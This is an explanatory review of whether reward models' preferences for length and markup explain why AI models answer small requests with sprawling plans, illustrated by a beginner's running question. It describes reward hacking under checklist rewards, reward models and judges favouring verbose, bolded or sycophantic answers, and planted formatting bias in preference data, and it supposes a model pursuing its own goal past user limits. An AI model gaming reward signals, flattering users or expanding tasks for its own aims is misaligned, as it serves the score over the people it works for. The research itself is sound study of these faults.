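# Do reward models' preferences for length and formatting explain sprawling AI plans?

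## What is a sprawling plan, and how could a reward model cause one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained to answer requests in text. They often answer a small request with a large plan. Suppose someone who has never exercised much asks, "How do I start running?" An assistant could answer in three sentences, telling them to go out three times this week and alternate a minute of easy jogging with two minutes of walking, to add a little more jogging each week, and to slow down whenever they are too breathless to talk. It could instead write a twelve-week programme that ends with a five-kilometre race and includes three named phases under separate headings, a list of equipment to buy, a section on diet, and a table for logging distance, pace and sleep. The person mentioned none of these things, although they might welcome some of them.

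The long answer could be a by-product of training, if the training signals favoured long and heavily formatted text. It could also come from something in the model that resembles the pursuit of a goal, such as getting this person to a finish line. The resulting text can look identical in both cases, but a model that enlarges the task to suit its own aim would be a more serious problem than a bad formatting habit, which is mostly a nuisance.

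### Words, markup and scope

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) describes a plan as step-by-step instructions towards a goal. It also uses a stricter definition from automated planning research, in which a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to one where the goal conditions hold. Here the starting state is a person who does not run, and the goal condition is roughly a person who runs regularly without getting hurt. Both answers count as plans on this definition. A sprawling plan is a multi-step plan with more steps, sections or scope than the request needed. This is hard to judge because the definition of a plan does not specify how much a request needs.

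"More" can refer to word count, markup or scope. Markup means headings, bullets, bold type and tables. Scope is the set of subgoals in the plan, and a plan sprawls when it includes subgoals that the user never raised. Each of the three can grow almost independently of the others. Padding the three sentences with encouragement until they fill a page increases only the word count. Setting them as three bullets under a bold heading changes the markup but not the wording. Adding the sentence "Enter a 5K in June, buy a heart-rate watch and cut out sugar" gives the plan three new subgoals in thirteen words.

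*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train assistants, gives an example similar to the running one. An early language model answers the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" with one sentence containing three tips. The modern reply has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a pointer to a clinician. Most of what it adds is words and markup, and its scope is barely wider because nearly every line is still about sleeping better.

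Evaluations of other AI systems make similar distinctions. *AutoTailor* (2026) includes a scale for judging tasks given to agents that operate websites. The ideal score goes to a task with all and only the necessary steps, and the next score up goes to a task with a clear main goal but some redundant steps. The scale measures scope, not wording. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice assistants, lists filler, too many facts at once, long lists read aloud and more background than the situation warrants as separate faults. These faults occur in speech, which has no bold type or tables, so an answer can be excessive without any markup.

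Whether a plan sprawls also depends on the request. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which each type of task has its own best level of conciseness, higher for a summary than for creative writing, so an extra paragraph that improves one answer can spoil another. People do ask for substantial plans. The tasks in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a study of how people use ChatGPT for long-term planning, included a weekly fitness plan and a weight-loss plan. Someone who asks for a twelve-week schedule should get one, probably with a table, but the person in the running example asked how to start.

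### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model that has only had its initial training on web text tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three steps that turn such a model into an assistant. Developers first train the model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer a rater chose. They use this data to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Finally, they train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

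In the middle step, a rater sees the two running answers side by side and picks, say, the twelve-week programme. The record holds the question, the winner and the loser, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have valued the gradual build-up, liked the tidy table, or skimmed both answers and assumed the longer one was more careful. The record also tends to omit how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a win or a loss before training.

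The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is the preferred one:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If the twelve-week programme scores 1.3 and the three sentences score 1.0, the gap is 0.3. Since e to the power −0.3 is about 0.74, the formula gives the programme a 1/1.74, or 57%, chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.3 and 101.0 would also give 57%.

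Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data are as probable as possible. (Formally, it minimises the negative logarithm of the probability above, averaged over all the pairs.) The formula can therefore also be used to work out the difference in scores from how often raters choose each answer. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 57 times in 100, the best-fitting scores put the longer answer about 0.3 ahead.

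The next step is policy optimisation, which trains the language model, called the policy, to earn high scores. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model limits how much the policy changes. In the basic set-up, the reward model scores each answer as a whole. If the twelve-week programme scores highly, training reinforces the tracking table along with the advice on pacing, whether or not the table raised the score.

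Human ratings are expensive, so developers also use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Their choices can replace human ones in preference data, and they can also rank finished models. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants. Under this prompt, the judge must consider depth and level of detail but must not let length influence its verdict. A judge, human or machine, would probably struggle to follow both instructions when one of the answers is a twelve-week programme.

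### Why longer answers can win without anyone liking length

Longer answers could win more often even if neither raters nor the reward models that learn from them favour length. The cause may be a confounder, a third factor that influences both an answer's length and its chance of winning, such as knowledge of the subject. A model with more knowledge of running may write answers that are more accurate and also longer, because it has more information to include. Raters who cared only about accuracy would then usually pick the longer answer.

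In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations from two families answered 24 open-ended exam questions, and the same six then graded all the answers, using an official answer key for most of the questions. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. Yet one family's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better, so length indicates completeness among answers to one question but not across writing styles. This is a reason not to read too much into a correlation between length and score, but it doesn't rule out length bias in ordinary raters, because a rater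 who compares two running plans has no answer key.

The same confounding can mislead a reward model during training, as *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates with a simulation. A hidden factor affects both the quality of an answer's content and its length, while human preference depends on content alone. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of the content. Length then carries some information that the noisy measure misses, so the fitted model rewards length even though the simulated humans have no preference for it. A policy can therefore earn more reward by writing longer answers without improving their content.

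Users can also be a source of confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive detailed technical answers, and happen to like detail. The equivalent here would be marathon veterans who ask about training zones and vote for the most detailed reply. A reward model trained on everyone's votes together might favor detail in general, and the beginner would then get an answer as detailed as one meant for a veteran.

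More data of the same kind may not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample. Because length partly predicts quality, the data may not distinguish it from a feature that raters wanted. In principle, it helps to change one attribute and hold the rest fixed. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of an attribute on a reward model as the average change in score when an answer gains that attribute and nothing else changes. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long answers in a dataset may also be more helpful. In the running example, the clean test would be to score the same three sentences as prose and as a bulleted list.

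### Four candidate explanations

The twelve-week programme has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results when someone edits the answer or changes the request.

A reward model has a length and format bias if it scores longer or more heavily formatted answers higher than their content justifies. Lambert suggests that this bias could start because longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and training fits the average taste of many raters. The book also prints answers to one question from the same model before and after training on preferences. The later answer has similar information, but it is longer and full of numbered lists and bold labels, even though the developers had used a length-controlled training method. If this bias explains the running programme, then either padding the three sentences or formatting them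 as bullets should raise their score, even with the same advice. The same headings should also appear when no plan is needed, such as when someone asks why runners get a stitch.

A reward for coverage favours answers that mention more topics. A rater, or a checklist of criteria that developers convert into a training score, gives credit for mentioning shoes, then warm-ups, then injuries, then diet, and deducts little or nothing for excessive length. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern after training on checklists, with gains concentrated in completeness and declines in conciseness and relevance. Under such a reward, a new line about blisters raises the score even in a plain paragraph, while padding does not, so the programme should sprawl mainly in scope.

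The long plan may instead be more useful. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove length bias from reward models, but acknowledges that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for length outright. If the long plan is more useful, beginners who receive the programme should be more likely to be running in week twelve than those who receive the three sentences. Length should also follow need, with a long answer for the person who feels lost and a short one for the person who wants to know whether to go out tonight. The plan would then contain no more than the request needed, so "sprawling" would be the wrong word. A rater's vote for the programme couldn't show whether it is more useful, so Balepur and colleagues measure which plan people choose separately from which plan lets them solve a problem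 quickly and accurately.

A goal-like disposition would be a different sort of cause. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" for a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In the running example, the model would be steering towards some outcome, such as the user finishing a race or a high mark from whatever is grading it, and the phases and tables would be means to that end. The parts of the programme should then fit together, with the equipment, diet and log all serving the race. The behaviour should also persist despite obstacles. If the user forbids tables and caps the answer at sixty words, a formatting habit can have almost no effect, but a model with an aim of this kind should find another way to pursue it, for example by spending its last sentence on the race or asking the user to report back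 every Sunday. These explanations can also be true together. A reward that favours ambitious plans might itself instil such a disposition, so a biased reward model would not by itself rule one out.

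## Do raters and reward models favour long, formatted answers?

A length and format bias can explain the twelve-week programme only if raters or reward models prefer long, formatted text to plainer text with the same content. In tests, people tend to choose a list over the same content in prose, but they often choose the shorter answer when the extra length adds little. Most LLM judges and reward models tested by 2025 leaned towards both length and markup. Some newer reward models lean towards shorter answers, at least in mathematics.

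Studies that only count the words and bullets in winning and losing answers are weak evidence of bias, because the answers may also differ in other ways that affect which one wins. Comparing two versions of the same answer, edited so that ideally only the length or markup differs, gives much better evidence, though its strength depends on how little else the edit changes.

### Human raters

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words and markup in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two AI answers. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Different models wrote the two answers in each comparison, so these gaps could exist because better models write more and format more.

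Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had more control over what raters saw. They used GPT-4 to write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, with lengths of about 100 or 50 words and planted factual or language errors in some answers. One answer with major errors, to a question about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. 377 paid online workers compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The language models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the pairs.

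Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Kind of answer | Words | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 100 | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct | about 50 | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors | about 100 | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
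| Several major factual errors | about 100 | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major factual errors | about 50 | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, while filling it with major errors lowered it by only 66. The experts instead rated short correct answers 137 points above long wrong ones, a win rate of about 69%, but this estimate is rough because it comes from 200 comparisons spread over twelve kinds of answer.

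The crowd's ratings may reflect inattention more than a strong preference for length. In a follow-up, Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy on its own. The crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955, so it seems to have missed most of the errors. A rater who does not check the facts can still see which answer is fuller. Inattention is still a problem for preference data, which records the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

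*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content fixed. It studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The team collected 100 questions for each feature; those for length and structure were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce it. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. They saw two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, because any side effects of rewriting should then appear in both.

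People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of the pairs that produced a majority, or about 30 out of 89. With a sample this small, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 24% to 44%, which is still below half. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three raters made the same choice in only about one length pair in six. Some people evidently liked the longer versions, so a developer could get a different result by recruiting different raters.

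People responded differently to lists. They chose the structured version about as often as the study's reward models, which chose it 89.5% of the time. The participants' rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because they were told to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made formatting seem more important. Also, the prompt printed in the paper for removing structure is actually an instruction to remove agreeable language. This looks like a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about what the raters compared.

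A preference for lists is also weaker in existing preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. If the running advice followed the same pattern, most raters would prefer its three sentences as bullets, but padding them with encouragement would probably make raters like them less.

### LLM judges

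Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". For each pattern except length, they also collected 200 answers that contained it, removed it, and had GPT-4 Turbo and several open models compare the versions with and without it. Ties count as half a win, so an evaluator with no preference would score about 50%. They did not run this test on people, so the models' win rates can't be compared with human ones.

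| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every pattern, including exclamation marks (80.5%) and affirmative openings (88.75%). The result for bold is the most convincing, because removing bold leaves every word in place, whereas removing a link may take away something useful. The preference for lists was milder than the 75.75% win rate in the paper's main table suggests. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs a tie, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. If each tie counts as half a win, those shares give a win rate of 71%, a little below the table's figure.

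Formatting can also outweigh a difference in content. In one example from the same paper, two answers both calculate the length of a building's shadow as 148.51 metres. GPT-4 ranked the slightly more rigorous answer first, but reversed the ranking after the researchers added bold type to the weaker one. The example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

The 2023 judges in Wu and Aji's experiment also gave length a lot of weight. GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, and Claude-1 rated them 130 points above. Like the experts, both judges rated short correct answers above long ones with major errors, so they were detecting some of the mistakes. But Wu and Aji read GPT-4's justifications and found cases where it had identified major errors and still chose the flawed answer over the short correct one, so inattention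 can't explain those choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar problem in newer judges. When they gave their edited pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also picked the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

A judge's instructions may reduce the effect. Zhang and colleagues compared two collections of GPT-4 judgements. In data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 gives a single overall verdict, 43% of preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 17% of the others. In UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 first scores instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, the shares were 3.2% and 2.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring these separately focuses GPT-4 on content. However,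 the comparison is loose because the two collections contain different answers and few in UltraFeedback use bold.

### Reward models

The other rows in the table above are open models that developers can use to score or compare answers during training. All of them strongly favoured bold, but they did not favour every kind of formatting. FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, and ArmoRM was almost neutral on lists. A further model, Zephyr, chose the bold version in 37.5% of pairs. Policies trained against different models could therefore pick up different habits.

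Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models on the same edited pairs that people had judged. The models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The gap is clear evidence of length bias, though the models' preference is fairly mild, only ten points above an even split. All four models learned from the same preference dataset, Skywork, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned from different data.

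Their results on vagueness are more relevant to scope. The researchers made answers vaguer by asking for an overview that touched briefly on a wider range of related topics, and more specific by asking for more depth on the most relevant topic at roughly the same length. In the running example, the vaguer page would mention shoes, diet, sleep and stretching, while the more specific one would explain how to alternate jogging with walking. The reward models scored the broad version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The questions were about language-technology research and the raters were the researchers themselves, who may value technical depth more than a beginner would. Even so, the result suggests that reward models can favour coverage separately from length.

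### Where the preference comes from

A reward model could pick up these preferences from small imbalances in its training data. The 65.5% figure for structured answers comes from a sample of the Skywork data, so a model that learned to reward lists was following its labels. Raters also favoured jargon, but less strongly, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of the edited pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%.

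Length fits this account less well. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length correlated with human choices about as strongly in the training sample as in the edited pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. The sample therefore doesn't obviously explain why the reward models favour length. The preference may come from the rest of the data or from the language models underlying the reward models, but the study doesn't settle this.

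Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training data by deliberately adding a formatting bias. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, after removing answers that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it, and trained a reward model on the combined data.

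| Share of planted pairs | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The roughly 100 planted pairs in the 0.14% row raised the win rate for lists by 20 points, and about 500 pairs raised the win rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs are unusually effective because the two answers differ only in format, so format is the only difference the reward model can learn from. In ordinary data, answers also differ in content, so a 0.7% share of naturally formatted winners would probably have much less effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can acquire a strong format bias from very little data, but not that commercial reward models acquired theirs this way.

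This kind of bias can affect the text that users see. The simplest way is through best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one, without any retraining of the model that writes the answers. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model whose training data included planted pairs favouring bold text (0.7% of the data) and lists (1.4%). As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text increased from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with a reward model trained without the planted pairs, so those pairs can't account for the whole increase.

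Training changed the writing much more. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy using pairs of better and worse answers. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the same biased reward model chose the best and worst as a pair. Before DPO, 0.4% of the policy's answers contained bold text and 27% contained lists. One pass of DPO on a fixed set of the policy's own answers raised these shares to 4.2% and 44.8%. When the researchers split the same number of prompts into three rounds, and the updated policy wrote fresh answers for each, the shares reached 26.9% and 55.6%.

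### Training a reward model to ignore length and format

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the preference for formatting by deleting every training pair with bold text or lists, but this removed 57% of their data and made the reward model worse at recognising good answers. They had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of markup, and developers then use only the quality score. This reduced the win rate for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

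Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature and rewrote the losing answer to exaggerate that feature. They kept the original winner, so the answer with the feature always lost. After training on about 1,000 such pairs for length, the reward models chose the longer version about 45% of the time, down 15.2 percentage points and closer to the human rate of 33.7%. Their RewardBench scores barely changed.

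However, the share of pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people about length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11. A model may choose long answers less often overall and still choose them in the wrong places. For structure, where the models had already matched people, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although that change could also be chance. The added pairs seem to have trained the models to penalise length and lists in general, rather than only where they don't help.

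### Newer reward models and long maths answers

Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in recent models. They used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset because a correct solution stays correct however long it is. For each problem, they had a small language model write a correct solution and an incorrect one, then expand the correct one to at least two or three times its length without changing the answer. They then checked whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version and then the verbose one.

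Four of the five reward models were at or near the top of a current leaderboard, and their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers. The fifth, from 2023, uses the older DeBERTa architecture and had no such correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
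| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

These figures are hard to interpret without the length of the incorrect answers, which averaged 184 words. In the first column, the concise correct answers averaged 171 words, so length does little to distinguish them from the incorrect ones. In the second column, the verbose correct answers averaged 477 words, about 2.6 times as long as the incorrect ones, so a reward model that simply picked the longer text would look very accurate.

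DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the lengths were similar, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long text and hardly any ability to check arithmetic. The newer models could usually identify the correct solution at similar lengths, but they chose wrongly more often when the correct solution was longer. The AllenAI model was only slightly better than chance in the verbose condition.

The small model that wrote the verbose solutions might also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. Fein and colleagues do not mention rechecking the solutions for errors, but a second part of their experiment makes errors less likely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. They found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it. Accuracy on the verbose solutions then rose from 56.2% to 75.5%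 for the AllenAI model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, while DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. If scattered arithmetic mistakes had caused the drop in the first two models, removing a single direction should not have reversed it. Skywork-Llama-8B barely improved, though, so length may not explain the whole drop in every model.

The test also has no verbose incorrect answers, so it can't show whether the newer models penalise length equally in right and wrong solutions or whether extra text makes the reasoning harder for them to follow. The result is still bad for a maths tutor, since a reward model shouldn't choose a wrong answer because the right one is verbose.

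### Are the longer answers simply better?

Some long answers win because they are more useful, so a correlation between length and success is weak evidence that raters favour length itself. This limitation applies to the Chatbot Arena counts and to earlier work by Singhal and colleagues that found correlations between length and the labels in preference data.

It also applies in part to Wu and Aji's experiment. A correct answer of 100 words usually contains more information than one of 50, and the judging criteria explicitly included the level of detail. When the experts rated helpfulness separately, they scored long correct answers at 1208 and short ones at 979, which is reasonable if the extra 50 words were useful. The better evidence of a problem is that many raters and judges preferred fuller answers even when they contained factual errors.

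The objection is much weaker against the edited pairs. Bold type adds no information, so usefulness can explain a 95% win rate for bold only if bold makes the same words much easier to read. The edits for length can add information. In a sample pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. Such additions should have helped the longer versions, yet people still chose the shorter ones about two times in three. It is therefore hard to argue that the reward models' 60% reflects what readers find useful.

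Correlations can also exaggerate how much bias remains in the newer reward models. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, Fein and colleagues found that the four newer models' scores still rose with length. Their rank correlations were between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. But these figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and easier to score highly. In a separate test, they generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt. For the newer models, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.13.

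Three of those four correlations were slightly positive, so the penalty for length in the maths test does not hold consistently for general requests. A question about running is more like an AlpacaEval prompt than a maths problem, so a recent reward model might give a longer answer a very small advantage or none, although none of these experiments varied the number of steps in a plan. The evidence for an advantage from bold text and lists is stronger but comes mostly from older models.

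## How does training turn a slight preference into a strong habit?

A reward model that gives long answers only a small bonus can still produce a policy that writes long answers almost every time. Policy optimisation pushes towards whatever scores higher, rather than matching how often raters chose each kind of answer, and the main restraint is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a 2023 study that traced this effect during training, most of the gain in reward on two of three datasets came from writing longer answers. Some newer checklist-based training has also produced much longer answers, but the evidence suggests that it mainly rewards mentioning more things.

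### From a 57% preference to a 95% habit

The drift penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the frozen starting model, called the reference model, and it grows as the two move apart. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

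where β sets the cost of drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind the DPO method that Zhang and colleagues used, includes a derivation of the best possible policy under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its score, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The proof rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no policy can do better than π*.

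For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out and the formula becomes a rule about odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers the running question with the three sentences half the time and the twelve-week programme the other half. The reward model scores the programme 0.3 higher, which corresponds to raters preferring it 57% of the time. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and e³ is about 20. The odds of the long programme go from 1:1 to about 20:1, so the policy now writes it about 95% of the time.

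| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% |

In the first row, the policy gives the long answer 57% of the time, matching the raters, because with β at 1 and an even start the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference. If the 57% means that 43 in 100 people really want the short answer, the policy in the third row gives it to them only one time in twenty.

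The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward scores. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore train quite different policies if one spreads its scores more widely.

The formula also describes an ideal that real training only approaches. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study excessive agreement with users. They note that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, approximates the ideal policy when training runs nearly to convergence and the model is flexible enough. In the running example, training that stops early would probably end between 50% and 95%.

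Independent errors by raters tend to cancel out before they reach the policy, but according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a shift that raters share can persist into the policy. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real systems.

### Why the starting model matters

This kind of training changes how often a policy gives each answer, so the result depends on how often the reference model already gives it. If the reference model wrote the twelve-week programme only 10% of the time, the same bonus and the same β of 0.1 would raise its share to 69%. From 1%, the share would rise to 17%. If the reference model never wrote such a programme, the formula would keep its share at zero. The same biased reward therefore produces more long, structured answers in a model that already learned to write them in earlier training.

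Real answers also differ in many ways at once. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common at the optimum exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the reference model's answers, where r is the reward score and a smaller β means stronger training pressure. Under weak pressure, headings spread if answers with headings have a higher average score than answers without them. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

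Suppose half the running answers have headings, and one in twenty of those scores 2 while the rest score 0. Every plain answer scores 0.2. Plain answers then have twice the average score of answers with headings, so weak pressure favours them. With β at 0.1, however, training favours the rare high scorers so strongly that nearly every answer ends up with headings. An average preference measured before training therefore does not always predict what training will produce.

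Best-of-n sampling also amplifies preferences, but it uses only the ranking of the answers. If the length bonus were the only difference in score, even a tiny bonus would make the best of four answers long whenever at least one of them was long, which happens 94% of the time if long and short answers are equally likely. In practice, differences in content can easily outweigh a small bonus when a reward model ranks a handful of answers. At the KL optimum, by contrast, a bonus of 0.3 still multiplies the odds of a long answer by 20 however much the rest of the score varies, as long as the rest is unrelated to length.

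A behaviour can spread during training even if the reward doesn't respond to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in an output trait's average over one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplied each answer's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If the answers that gain probability tend to be long, average length rises, whatever caused them to gain it.

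The same researchers gave a small language model multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint about the answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right in a fixed share of the training questions. When that share was 50% or more, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. During training, following hints correlated with being correct, so the model learned to follow them even though the reward depended only on correctness. Long answers could become more common in the same way if they tend to contain more of what the reward is for.

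### How much of the improvement was just length?

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RLHF made answers longer, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) traced length from preference data to reward model to policy, using 7-billion-parameter language models and three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack has technical questions from StackExchange, with answers ranked by user votes. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

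| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations between reward and length, measured among eight answers to the same prompt, are surprisingly high given how slight the preference for longer answers was in the data. This suggests that the preference began to grow before any policy training.

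To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked the pairs of answers it was trained on. The models remained unsure about most pairs. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one. Length may have been the easiest pattern to learn. On WebGPT, the reward model agreed with the raters on only 61.5% of test pairs, not much better than the 55.7% from always choosing the longer answer.

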